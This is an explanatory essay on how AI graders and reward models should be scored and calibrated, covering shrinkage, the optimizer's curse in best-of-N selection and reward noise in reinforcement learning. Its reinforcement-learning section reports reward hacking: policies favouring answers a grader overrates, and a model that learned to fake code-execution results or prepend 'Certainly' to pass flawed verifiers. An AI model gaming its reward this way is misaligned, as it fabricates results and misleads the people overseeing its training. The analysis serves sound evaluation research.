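# Calibrated or unbiased: what AI graders and reward models should report, and to whom

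## What calibrated and unbiased mean, and why a noisy grader cannot be both

An AI grader is a model that scores another model's output. AI graders include reward models, which developers train on human preferences or labels; verifiers, which check an answer against a known solution or a set of tests; and LLM judges, which are general language models prompted for a score or a verdict. The verifiers in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) include an exact string match, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a run of generated code against test cases, and a small language model that answers yes or no. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that judges now supply both the benchmark scores used to evaluate models and the rewards used to train them.

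Graders make errors, and some make many. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 52 language models as graders of answers to health questions and compared their verdicts with reference labels from Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement ranged from 50.9% to 95.5%, while random guessing would have given about 50%.

A grader has to turn noisy evidence about an answer into a score. A calibrated score is the grader's best estimate of the answer's quality given that evidence, which usually lies closer to the average than the evidence alone would suggest. An unbiased score is one that comes out right on average for answers of each true quality. A grader with any noise cannot have both properties, though either could be described as "accurate on average". Which one is worth having depends on whether the score goes to a program that keeps the best of several answers, a training run, a human reader, or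 an average over thousands of answers.

### Fixing the score or fixing the truth

Let θ be the true quality of an output on some stated scale, and T the grader's score. The definitions of calibrated and unbiased differ in which of these they hold fixed.

- Calibrated: E[θ | T = s] = s. Collect every output with a score of 7, find out somehow what each is really worth, and the average is 7.
- Unbiased: E[T | θ] = θ. Collect every output that is really worth 7, look up the scores, and the average is 7.

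Weather forecasters have long worked with both properties. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, started from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, meaning how often each forecast occurs together with each outcome, and split it in two ways. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, explains that one split uses the distribution of observations given the forecast, and the other uses the distribution of forecasts given the observation. Calibration is a property of the first conditional distribution, and unbiasedness is a property of the second.

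A small example shows how much calibrated and unbiased scores can differ. Suppose the true quality of a pool of answers follows a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The grader's evidence is the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, also with standard deviation 1. If the grader reports that evidence unchanged, the score is unbiased, because the noise averages to zero at every level of quality.

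Now an answer comes in with a raw score of 8. It may be worth 8, with no luck involved, but answers that good are rare. It may also be worth 6.5 and have had 1.5 points of luck, and under these assumptions that is about nine times as likely. Averaged over all the possibilities, answers with a raw score of 8 are worth 6.5. The general rule is to keep only a share of the distance between the raw score and the average. That share is the shrinkage factor B:

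B = variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

Here B is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the calibrated estimate is 5 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 6.5. With a better grader, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, B would be 0.8 and the same raw score would become 7.4. With a noise standard deviation of 2, B would be 0.2 and the estimate would be 5.6. Statisticians call this pull toward the average shrinkage. The average is the mean of the prior, which represents what one believes about an answer before looking at it.

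If we group answers by their true worth instead, shrinkage biases their average scores. Answers that are really worth 8 have raw scores that average 8, but their scores after shrinkage average 6.5. On average, the calibrated grader underrates excellent answers and overrates terrible ones.

| | Raw score | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of answers truly worth 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Average true quality of answers with a score of 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
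| Variance of the scores (true quality has 1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 0.5 |

Raw scores vary more than the qualities they measure, because noise adds variance, while calibrated scores vary less than those qualities. An answer needs a raw score of 11 to get a calibrated score of 8. About one answer in 740 is truly worth 8 or more, but only about one in 90,000 gets a calibrated score that high. Counting high calibrated scores therefore misses most of the excellent answers.

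Something similar happens with real judges. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 configurations of LLM judges with workers' ratings of AI answers to tasks from their own occupations. The workers used a nine-point scale, on which 7 or higher meant that the answer was usable without edits. When Lyu and Thompson recalibrated the judges' scores to predict the workers' mean rating and counted the answers at 7 or above, the median error in the share of acceptable answers was 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the error over the whole pool to at most 0.1 points. Calibration applies to a particular quantity, so scores calibrated for the mean can still give the wrong share above a cutoff.

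The estimate is also calibrated only for a particular pool of answers. If we move the grader to a pool with mean 7 and the same spread, a raw 8 should give an estimate of 7.5, so the old estimate of 6.5 is a full point too low. An unbiased grader would stay unbiased in the new pool, because the definition of unbiasedness doesn't involve the pool.

Shrinkage halves the mean squared error in the example, but it lowers the expected squared error only for answers whose true quality is within about 1.7 points of the average, which is about 92% of them. For an answer whose true quality is 8, it raises the expected squared error from 1 to 2.5.

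A good ranking does not show whether a grader's scores are calibrated or unbiased. The raw and calibrated scores in the example put the answers in the same order. Lyu and Thompson give a starker case, in which a worker rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries exactly as the worker does, but three are usable by the worker's scores and none by the judge's.

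### Why noise rules out having both

The proof is short. Suppose that a score T is both unbiased and calibrated, and work out the average of the product Tθ in two ways. Grouping the outputs by true quality and using unbiasedness gives

E[Tθ] = E[θ · E[T | θ]] = E[θ²].

Grouping them by score and using calibration gives

E[Tθ] = E[T · E[θ | T]] = E[T²].

The mean squared error is E[(T − θ)²] = E[T²] − 2E[Tθ] + E[θ²]. If the grader is both calibrated and unbiased, the three averages on the right are equal, so the error is zero and the score always equals the true quality. A grader that makes any errors therefore cannot be both.

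Comparing variances also shows why a noisy grader cannot be both. An unbiased score is the truth plus noise, so it varies more than the truth. A calibrated score varies less, because the truth is that score plus whatever the grader failed to find out. A score can be both only when there is no noise and nothing left to find out.

Statisticians know this as a theorem about Bayes estimates. A Bayes estimate is the best guess given the evidence and a prior. If the penalty is the square of the error, that guess is the average of θ given the evidence, and it can be unbiased only if its expected loss is zero. Bickel and Blackwell (1967), in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*, credited this squared-error result to an earlier theorem. They extended the conflict between Bayes estimates and unbiasedness to a wider class of penalties and gave counterexamples to show where it no longer holds.

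The lecture notes *Bayes estimation* (2003) illustrate the theorem with a success rate. Suppose a model solves a problem with unknown probability p and succeeds k times in n independent attempts. The familiar estimate k/n is unbiased. If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, the Bayes estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After three successes in three attempts, k/n is 1, which implies that the model will never fail, and the Bayes estimate is 0.8. But if the model in fact never fails, the Bayes estimate is 0.8 after every set of three attempts, so it is biased for that model. The notes treat this bias as the lesser fault, which seems right for anyone who has to bet on the next attempt.

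A noisy score can be both calibrated and unbiased if the prior is "improper", meaning that its total probability is infinite. If true quality were spread evenly over the entire number line, for example, there would be no average to shrink toward, and the raw score would satisfy both definitions. No real pool of answers is distributed that way. With an ordinary prior, a score that satisfies both definitions must equal the true quality θ if θ has a finite mean or is never negative. Bickel and Mallows (1988) studied pairs of variables that meet both conditions in *A Note on Unbiased Bayes Estimates*, and Consonni and Veronese (1993) took up the improper case in *Unbiased Bayes Estimates and Improper Priors*.

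Being unbiased is even harder on a scale with a top and a bottom. If scores run from 1 to 10, a grader can err only downward on an answer worth 10, so any error makes that answer's average score lower than 10.

### Two slopes, and two opposite verdicts on the same data

One can also measure the conflict by fitting two straight lines. The line that predicts the score from the truth has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of the truth, which is 1 for an unbiased grader. The line that predicts the truth from the score has a slope equal to the covariance divided by the variance of the score, which is 1 for a calibrated grader. The product of the two slopes is the squared correlation between score and truth, which is below 1 for every imperfect grader, so if one slope is 1, the other must be below 1.

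In the example, the product of the two slopes, which equals the squared correlation, is 0.5. The raw score has slopes of 1 and 0.5, and the calibrated score has slopes of 0.5 and 1. Rescaling raises one slope and lowers the other by the same factor, so the product stays the same. If the product is low, the grader is noisy and rescaling won't fix it. If one slope is well above 1, the scale is off and rescaling will help. A slope of 1 doesn't guarantee that a score is calibrated or unbiased, because a curve can have the right average slope and still miss the diagonal in places.

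One compromise is to rescale the scores until they spread exactly as widely as the true values. In the example, that means multiplying each score's deviation from 5 by about 0.71. The slope of truth on score and the slope of score on truth are then both 0.71. If an analyst groups the answers by score, those scored 8 are worth 7.1 on average, so the grader looks overconfident, with scores too far from the middle. If the analyst groups the same answers by true value, those worth 8 get an average score of 7.1, so the grader looks underconfident.

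Psychologists found the same problem in human judgment. Some research started with the objective probability of an event, compared it with the probabilities people stated, and found underconfidence. Other research started with the stated probabilities, compared them with how often people were right, and found overconfidence. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev et al., 1994) reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data can produce both findings, depending on the method of analysis. It then reproduced both findings with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgments before they state them.

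Some concluded from this that overconfidence is a statistical artefact. Harvey (1997) objected that they use the word for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The dispute matters less for graders. When a user sees a raw score of 8, the answer is worth 6.5 on average, whether the 1.5-point gap comes from random noise or from some deeper fault in the grader. The same gap is why the top-scoring answer in a batch tends to disappoint.

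In practice nobody observes true quality, so analysts use human ratings instead. Suppose true quality has standard deviation 1, a grader reports it perfectly, and human ratings equal it plus noise that also has standard deviation 1. The slope of the score on the ratings, which tests unbiasedness, is then 0.5, so the perfect grader appears to squeeze its scores toward the middle. The slope of the ratings on the score, which tests calibration, is still 1, because the rating errors average out among answers with the same score, provided they are unrelated to the grader's own errors. Noisy human ratings can therefore support a test of calibration, but a test of unbiasedness must first correct for the noise.

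*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, compared LLM judges with human raters on an essay set scored from 0 to 1000. The judges scored 62 points above the humans on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 below on the strongest fifth. Sorting essays by a noisy score produces this pattern by itself, and the audit had sorted them by the same human scores it compared with the judges'. The gaps therefore did not establish severe score compression, meaning scores that span a narrower range than the qualities they measure. The researchers then used a second set of essays with two independent raters. They sorted by the first rater and compared the judges with the second, whose errors had not affected the sorting. As a placebo, they ran the same comparison between the two raters. Without a check of this kind, a slope of score on truth is weak evidence of compression. Compression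 is also not always a fault, because a calibrated grader compresses its scores by design.

### Calibration without information

In the example, a grader that gives every output a 5 is perfectly calibrated, because the average true quality of those outputs is 5. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, made the same point with a forecaster whose daily forecast is always the long-run frequency of rain. The forecasts are well calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows that frequency.

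They therefore compared calibrated forecasters by a second quality, refinement. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone could produce the second's predictions by randomly scrambling the first's, with the result still calibrated. The daily repeater is the least refined, and the forecaster who says 0 or 1 and is always right is the most refined. Many pairs in between cannot be ranked.

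For graders, the variance of the scores is a rough substitute. If a score is calibrated, its mean squared error equals the variance of the truth minus the variance of the score. In the example, the constant score 5 has variance 0 and error 1, the calibrated score has variance 0.5 and error 0.5, and a perfect grader has variance 1 and error 0. Higher variance means more information only if the scores are calibrated, since anyone can increase the variance by stretching the scale.

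Calibration alone does not make a score useful, which is easy to forget when a correction seems to work. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that replacing every judge score with the population mean gets the overall average exactly right but gives no information about any single answer. Similarly, in Lyu and Thompson's data, a constant fitted without any judge estimated the overall acceptance share about as well as the recalibrated judges did. Unbiasedness alone is not enough either, because a raw score with noise of standard deviation 10 is still unbiased.

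### Pass or fail, and expected calibration error

Often the true value θ is either 1 or 0, as when code passes its tests or fails them. The score is then the probability that the answer passes. Calibration means that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 pass. Unbiasedness would require passing answers to average 1 and failing ones to average 0. Since no probability exceeds 1, every passing answer would have to score exactly 1.

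Real forecasts fall far short of that, and they don't need to reach it. In the aircraft-icing outlooks that Brown used as an example, the forecast probability averaged 0.52 and icing occurred 52% of the time. The average forecast was only 0.59 when icing occurred and 0.45 when it did not. Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proves that the share of answers a judge passes matches the true pass rate on average, whatever that rate is, only if the judge makes no mistakes.

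The usual measure of miscalibration in the pass-or-fail case is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives the standard method, which sorts the n answers into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that passed, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size.

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / n) × |share passed in bin − average score in bin|

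Suppose a grader gives 60 answers a score of 0.9, of which 48 pass, and 40 answers a score of 0.3, of which 14 pass. The pass rates are 0.80 and 0.35, so they differ from the scores by 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A reliability diagram plots the score against the pass rate for the same bins, so a calibrated grader's points lie on the diagonal.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that ECE estimates are statistically biased and depend on the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. If a wide bin holds some answers that the grader overrates and others that it underrates, the errors cancel and do not show up in the ECE. Narrow bins hold few answers, so chance can create a gap between the grader's probabilities and the share of correct answers even when the grader is calibrated. If a bin holds ten answers and the grader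 correctly gives each a probability of 0.5, the average gap is 0.12. With a hundred answers, it is 0.04. One remedy, ECESweep, increases the number of bins as long as the share of correct answers keeps rising from one bin to the next.

A low ECE can also be uninformative, as the constant 5 is. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when most answers are correct, a uniformly confident predictor can score deceptively well. If 95% of answers pass, a grader that reports 0.95 for every answer has an ECE of zero.

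### Other things that people call bias

So far, "bias" has meant an error that remains after averaging over outputs of the same true quality. The literature on graders uses the word for at least four other things.

Forecasters, including Brown, often use "bias" to mean the overall average error, which is the mean forecast minus the mean outcome. Having no bias in this sense is a much weaker condition. In the five-point example, the raw score, the calibrated score and the constant 5 all have an overall error of zero, but only the raw score is unbiased at each level of quality. Lyu and Thompson use the overall sense when they report a median bias of −1.18 points across their judges. Recalibration removed nearly all of that bias without making the judges unbiased at each level of quality.

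Length bias, position bias and self-preference are different again, because they mean that a score depends on something other than quality, such as the number of words, the order of the answers or whether the judge wrote the answer itself. A grader can have a severe length bias and still be unbiased in the statistical sense. If it adds half a point to long answers and takes half a point from short ones, and both are equally common at every quality level, the errors cancel and the average score at each level is correct. This section's arithmetic treats such errors as noise, but a writer can learn to exploit them.

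Social bias means unfair treatment, such as giving lower scores to equally good essays by speakers of a particular dialect. Neither definition above rules it out, because each averages over everyone.

Finally, researchers in reinforcement learning speak of unbiased gradients. The gradient is the direction in which to adjust the policy, the model in training, so that its expected reward rises fastest. Training estimates the gradient from samples, and the estimate is unbiased if it is right on average. The reward here is whatever the grader reports, so a grader that rewards only length can still supply unbiased gradients, which on average push the policy toward longer answers.

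## Choosing the best of many scored candidates

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same prompt, a grader scores them, and a program keeps the answer with the highest score. The program only compares scores, so calibration and unbiasedness often don't affect which answer it keeps. But the winning score is too high on average, even if the grader is unbiased.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They were writing about business decisions in which analysts estimate the value of several projects and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, a project picked at random will on average be worth its estimate, but the project with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than its estimate. This is because a project can get a high estimate by being valuable or by being overestimated, and picking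 the highest favours both. The winner's curse in auctions is closely related. When builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the costs. Many writers now use the two names interchangeably.

In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, all of it error. The average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, according to figures that Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces from the original paper.

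Ben-Haim also gives a short proof, which compares the pick (the option with the highest estimate) with the option that is truly best. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. So the pick's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the pick's must average zero or more. The proof doesn't require bell curves or equal noise.

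The overestimate shrinks when the options differ in value, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the paper's figures after finding a mistake in their simulation. If the three true values are one noise standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the published 0.22. If they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05, even though the executive then picks the best project 92% of the time.

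### The best of 64

In the running example, true quality averages 5 and raw scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. If a single score falls below v with probability F(v), the highest of N independent scores falls below v with probability F(v)^N. For N = 64, the highest raw score averages about 8.3. The shrinkage factor is 0.5, so the winner's true quality averages 5 + 0.5 × (8.3 − 5), or about 6.65.

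| Answers sampled | Winning raw score | True quality of the winner | True quality of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 7.5 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 1000 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 8.2 |

Selection clearly works here. It delivers about 71% of the improvement that a perfect grader would, at every N. But the winning score rises two points for each point of true quality, so anyone who judges the method by its scores will think it twice as effective as it is. (With other kinds of error, true quality can even fall as N grows.)

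### The same choice, with a better forecast

If every candidate's score is equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so raw and calibrated scores pick the same answer. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the problem is the over-optimistic forecast, not the decision.

The forecast matters when the winner is compared with something outside the batch. Suppose a program releases an answer only if its expected quality is at least 7, and otherwise passes the prompt to a person. The winner among 64 candidates typically has a raw score of 8.3, which is above 7, but its expected quality is 6.65, so the prompt should go to a person. To apply the rule correctly, the program can use calibrated scores, or it can keep the raw scores and raise the threshold to 9.

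Calibrated scores avoid the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior by Bayes' rule and rank the options by the results. A reader's comment on Muehlhauser (2011), *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes their reason, which they call "proper conditioning". When choosing, the chooser knows the scores but not the true qualities. A calibrated score is right on average given the scores, and the scores alone determine the winner, so picking the highest adds no further error.

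This argument holds only if the scores are calibrated given all the scores in the batch. Most calibration tests check less than that. Suppose half the variance in true quality comes from the prompt, because some prompts are easy, and half from differences between answers to the same prompt. A grader that shrinks every score halfway to 5 is still calibrated over the whole pool. Among 64 answers to one prompt, though, only a third of the variation in scores reflects quality. The highest-scoring answer has an average calibrated score of 6.4, but its true quality averages 6.0. To remove the remaining gap, the grader would have to shrink scores toward the average for that prompt, which it can estimate quite well from the other 63 scores.

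### Scoring the winner again

If a judge's errors change from call to call, one can also score the winner a second time and report the new score, which doesn't include the luck that helped it win.

Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* how to do this with existing scores. Suppose a judge has scored every candidate three times. Their method picks the candidate with the highest average of its first two scores and records that candidate's third score. It repeats this with each of the other scores held out in turn, then averages the three recorded scores. The result is an unbiased estimate of the judge's expected score for an answer chosen using two scores per candidate.

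This estimate is not unbiased for an answer chosen with all three scores. Shah and Li prove that, without further assumptions about the scores, no method can compute an unbiased estimate from the existing table unless the selector uses fewer scores per candidate than the table holds. If the winner gets one new score, the selector can use every score in the table.

Requiring an unbiased estimate also reduces accuracy. Let K be the number of scores per candidate, and let the selector use all but one of them. With bell-shaped noise of variance σ², the worst-case squared error of the best unbiased method shrinks in proportion to σ²/√K, compared with σ²/K if some bias is acceptable. A hundred times as many scores therefore cut the squared error about tenfold if the method must be unbiased, rather than a hundredfold. This disadvantage disappears if the selector uses a fixed number of scores as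 K grows.

The holdout method reduced error in one simulation and increased it in another. In the first, a selector chose among eight candidates using a single score for each, with a noise standard deviation of 0.6. With eight scores per candidate for the evaluation, the holdout method had a root mean squared error of 0.14, compared with 0.83 for reusing the selection scores. In the second, the selector used 15 of 16 scores, and two of the eight candidates tied for best. The holdout method had a mean squared error of 0.118, nearly twice the 0.063 from reporting the highest average score.

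All these results assume that a judge's errors are independent from one call to the next. When Shah and Li gave a candidate's scores a correlation of 0.4, with a noise standard deviation of 0.4, an upward bias of 0.14 reappeared. They used only synthetic scores, so how far real judges meet the assumption is an open question. Many reward models fail it completely because they return the same score for the same answer every time. With such a model, scoring the winner again gives 8.3 again. If half of the noise variance in the running example persisted between calls, a fresh score for the best of 64 would average 7.5. That is a fair estimate of the judge's score on another call, but it is still about 0.8 above the answer's true quality.

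### Errors that survive a second look

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) also concerns persistent errors. It examines research that estimates a model from past data, uses it to find better decisions, and reports the improvement. Of 55 such papers in *Management Science*, 53 used an estimated model to calculate the improvement, and 35 of those used the same model that had picked the decisions. Some defended this by pointing out that the model was accurate, stable across samples and well calibrated. Other possible defences are that the past decisions were random, that the family of models includes the true one, or that the decisions were chosen and evaluated on separate data. Bastani and colleagues prove that the winner's curse can occur even when all of these conditions hold.

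In one of their examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, peaks at 99% of the maximum dose, and then drops to zero at the maximum. A straight line through the origin fits the data very well, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak benefit. But the line keeps rising, so the optimiser picks the maximum dose, where the model predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the true benefit is zero. A second line fitted to new data doesn't help, because it comes out the same as the first.

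In their other main example, shrinkage itself causes the error. Suppose that refugees with more of some trait find work more easily wherever they live, but nearly everyone in the data went to city B. It is then hard to tell from the data whether the trait helps everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, which shrinks a model's coefficients toward zero, attributes the benefit equally to the two explanations. The model then recommends B for people with much of the trait and city A for the rest, and predicts a gain from this sorting when there is none. A second model, trained on separate data, makes the same error and so confirms the false gain.

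Bastani and colleagues also simulated refugee placement in 43 locations, with outcomes set so that no assignment could beat a random one on average. Model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching, made with similar methods, range from 22% to 75%. The published gains may still be real, and one of the teams behind them has since developed estimates that do not depend on such a model.

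The proofs are compatible with Smith and Winkler's remedy, which requires the right estimate for whatever the optimiser may pick. A model can be accurate and calibrated over past data and still be badly wrong about a rare case, and an optimiser will search for exactly that case. Bastani and colleagues say the curse disappears if the predictions are unbiased for every possible decision and come from data that played no part in the choice. Another solution is to take past decisions made at random with known probabilities and measure what happened whenever the random decision matched the recommended one. For best-of-N, the nearest equivalent is to have someone check the quality of the selected answers directly, since testing the grader on ordinary answers may miss the errors that selection favours.

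### When the noise differs

So far we have assumed that the grader is equally noisy for every candidate. If it isn't, the curse can lead us to pick a worse candidate, as well as to overestimate the one we pick.

Suppose one answer has a score of 8 with a noise standard deviation of 2, and another has a score of 7 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The shrinkage factors are 0.2 and 0.8, so the calibrated estimates are 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6 and 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6. The answer with the lower score is the better choice by one point, so comparing the raw scores directly would pick the wrong one, even though both scores are unbiased.

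Selection makes this worse because most of the extreme scores come from the noisiest scoring. If half of the 64 answers are scored at each noise level, the highest raw score nearly always belongs to a noisily scored answer, and the winner is worth about 6.0 on average. Ranking by calibrated scores raises that average to about 6.85. Discarding the 32 noisily scored answers and ranking the rest by raw score does practically as well.

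A reader of Muehlhauser's post made the same point with boxes of coins. One box held 50 coins and was labelled accurately. Nine others held 45 coins each, but each label included a random error, the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the labels ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who chose the box with the highest label would get 45 coins instead of 50.

### The dispute among charity evaluators

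Donors who compare charities face this problem especially, because some estimates rest on careful trials and others on guesswork. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against people who multiply rough guesses to estimate the good done per dollar, defend the result as unbiased, and give to whatever has the highest estimate. His post doesn't mention the optimizer's curse, as Coverage Critic (2019) noted, but the reasoning is much the same.

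Karnofsky's clearest example is a choice between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Nearly everyone would trust the 4.75 more. The website BeerAdvocate handled such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site-wide mean of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. The same formula gives 3.97 for the restaurant with three reviews and 4.70 for the one with 200.

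Karnofsky complained that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten instead of one or a hundred. The shrinkage formula gives a reason. With v independent reviews, the share of the deviation to keep is v / (v + m), where m is the noise variance of one review divided by the variance of true quality. So ten is right if the noise variance of one review is ten times the variance of true quality among beers. The same formula works for a judge that scores some answers more often than others, as long as its errors are independent.

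Karnofsky modeled estimates of charities' value with a normal prior and normally distributed errors, using mathematics by Dario Amodei. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone claims a value of X with an error whose standard deviation is also X, the adjusted estimate is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is adjusted to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, so beyond 1, more extravagant claims lead to lower estimates.

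Few critics disputed that estimates need adjusting. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting for the rival group Giving What We Can, agreed but replied that the adjustment must suit the actual distribution, which is not always a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale. Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the spread matters. Suppose a charity that saves a life for $100 is at the threshold of the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, the typical one spends about $4,500 to save a life. If they span a factor of 10, it spends about $260. Karnofsky thought that one could rarely calculate the adjustment properly and preferred to rely partly on intuition. People who build graders have less reason to rely on intuition, because they can score thousands of answers, repeat the scoring and compare the results with human ratings.

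*How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) considers 2,000 imaginary medical trials. True quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half. Given a trial's result, its expected quality is half that result in the first group and a tenth of it in the second. Almost all of the highest results therefore come from the noisier group, even though the trials with the highest expected quality are almost all in the less noisy one.

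Neyman then hides which trial is which. A very high result is now evidence that the trial was noisy. A result of 3 implies an expected quality of about 0.62, but a result of 5 implies only about 0.53. A selector that sees only the scores can therefore choose wrongly by taking the highest, even though each score is unbiased.

One reply to Neyman was that these effects depend on noise being about as large as the real differences between interventions. If true quality is heavy-tailed, so that the best interventions are far better than the rest, ordinary noise hardly matters at the top. For example, if the chance that quality exceeds t falls in proportion to 1/t², and the noise is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1, a result of 10 should be reduced by only about 0.3. With Neyman's bell-shaped prior, it would drop to 5.

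Neyman answered that the noise may grow with the effect one is trying to measure, which would bring the problem back. The critic countered that a trial's sampling error shrinks as more people take part. That is correct, but a grader also makes lasting misjudgements, which do not shrink with repetition. The critic's argument also helps little on a scale from 1 to 10, where no answer can be ten standard deviations better than average. It is stronger for open-ended quantities, such as how much faster a program runs, provided the errors are not heavy-tailed too.

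### What the order depends on

A selector that must return one answer from a batch needs the candidates in order of expected quality, but the scores don't have to be on the right scale. Doubling every score doesn't change the order, and neither does an error that all the candidates share, such as two extra points on each score. If the scores are equally noisy and the candidates share a bell-shaped prior, the raw scores already give the right order.

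Calibration becomes necessary when the noise differs across candidates, for instance when the grader can run one answer's code but has to judge another's by reading it. It is also necessary when the priors differ, as when a batch mixes answers from a strong model and a weak one, because the same raw score then suggests a better answer if it comes from the strong model. In both cases the grader must be calibrated separately for each kind of candidate. Using one shrinkage factor for the whole batch would improve the average forecast but leave the same answer on top, even if it is the wrong one.

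## Reinforcement learning on a grader's scores

Reinforcement learning uses a grader's scores to adjust the model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Best-of-N uses the scores only to pick one answer and leaves the model unchanged, so only their order matters. In reinforcement learning, the distances between scores matter too.

### Where the score enters

For a given prompt, the policy assigns each possible answer y a probability π(y). In the simplest policy-gradient method, the policy samples several answers, the grader scores them, and the training program moves the model's parameters in the direction of the average of

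score(y) × ∇ log π(y)

The second factor is the gradient of the log-probability, which gives the direction to change the parameters to raise the probability of y fastest. The score only sets how far to move in that direction.

Most programs first subtract the average score of all the answers to a prompt from each answer's score. The result is the answer's "advantage". If four answers score 8, 6, 5 and 5, their average is 6 and their advantages are 2, 0, −1 and −1. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely.

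### Fresh noise and fixed errors

An LLM judge may give an answer a 6 on one call and an 8 on the next. If its scores for each answer average to that answer's true quality, the average update is the same as with perfect scores. The noise makes any single update less reliable, but it cancels over many updates. A policy rarely writes the same long answer twice, but similar answers move the parameters in similar directions, so noise cancels across them too.

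The error of a trained reward model is usually fixed, and the policy can raise its average score by writing answers that the model overrates, even if the model is unbiased at each quality level. For example, the grader described earlier adds half a point to long answers and takes half a point from short ones. A policy that starts with equal numbers of both can raise its average score by half a point by writing only long answers, without getting any better. To rule this out, the error must average zero for each kind of answer that the policy could learn to write more often.

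In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added random or systematic errors to an exact verifier to compare their effects. Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which the verifier accepted any output that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code and make up the result of running it. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact verifier. When the trigger word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, and once every answer passed, it had little left to learn from.

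A verifier's error rate at the start of training poorly predicted how much harm it would do. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the true one, on either side. By about step 50, nearly every answer passed and accuracy stopped improving. A stricter verifier accepted such answers only on one side. It made fewer errors at the start but did more harm. Egashira and colleagues suggest that models trained with it learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

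Systematic rejections did less damage, because a policy can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then rose.

### The best estimate as a reward

Suppose the grader's information I is fixed, for instance because the developer has finished training the reward model. The policy's average quality is the sum of π(y) × θ(y) over all answers. Nobody knows θ(y), but the expected value of that sum, given the information, is

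Σ π(y) × E[θ(y) | I]

The right reward for a policy that should maximise expected quality is therefore E[θ(y) | I], the posterior mean. This holds because the objective is linear in the reward, meaning that each answer's quality enters only once, multiplied by a probability. How uncertain the estimate is makes no difference. An answer that is certainly worth 7 earns the same reward as one that is equally likely to be worth 4 or 10. (A developer who particularly wants to avoid the 4 needs a different objective, such as one with a penalty for uncertainty.)

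Many training objectives also subtract a KL penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. The penalty doesn't depend on θ, so the argument still holds. A posterior mean also avoids the optimizer's curse, as long as it is correct for the new answers the policy produces during training.

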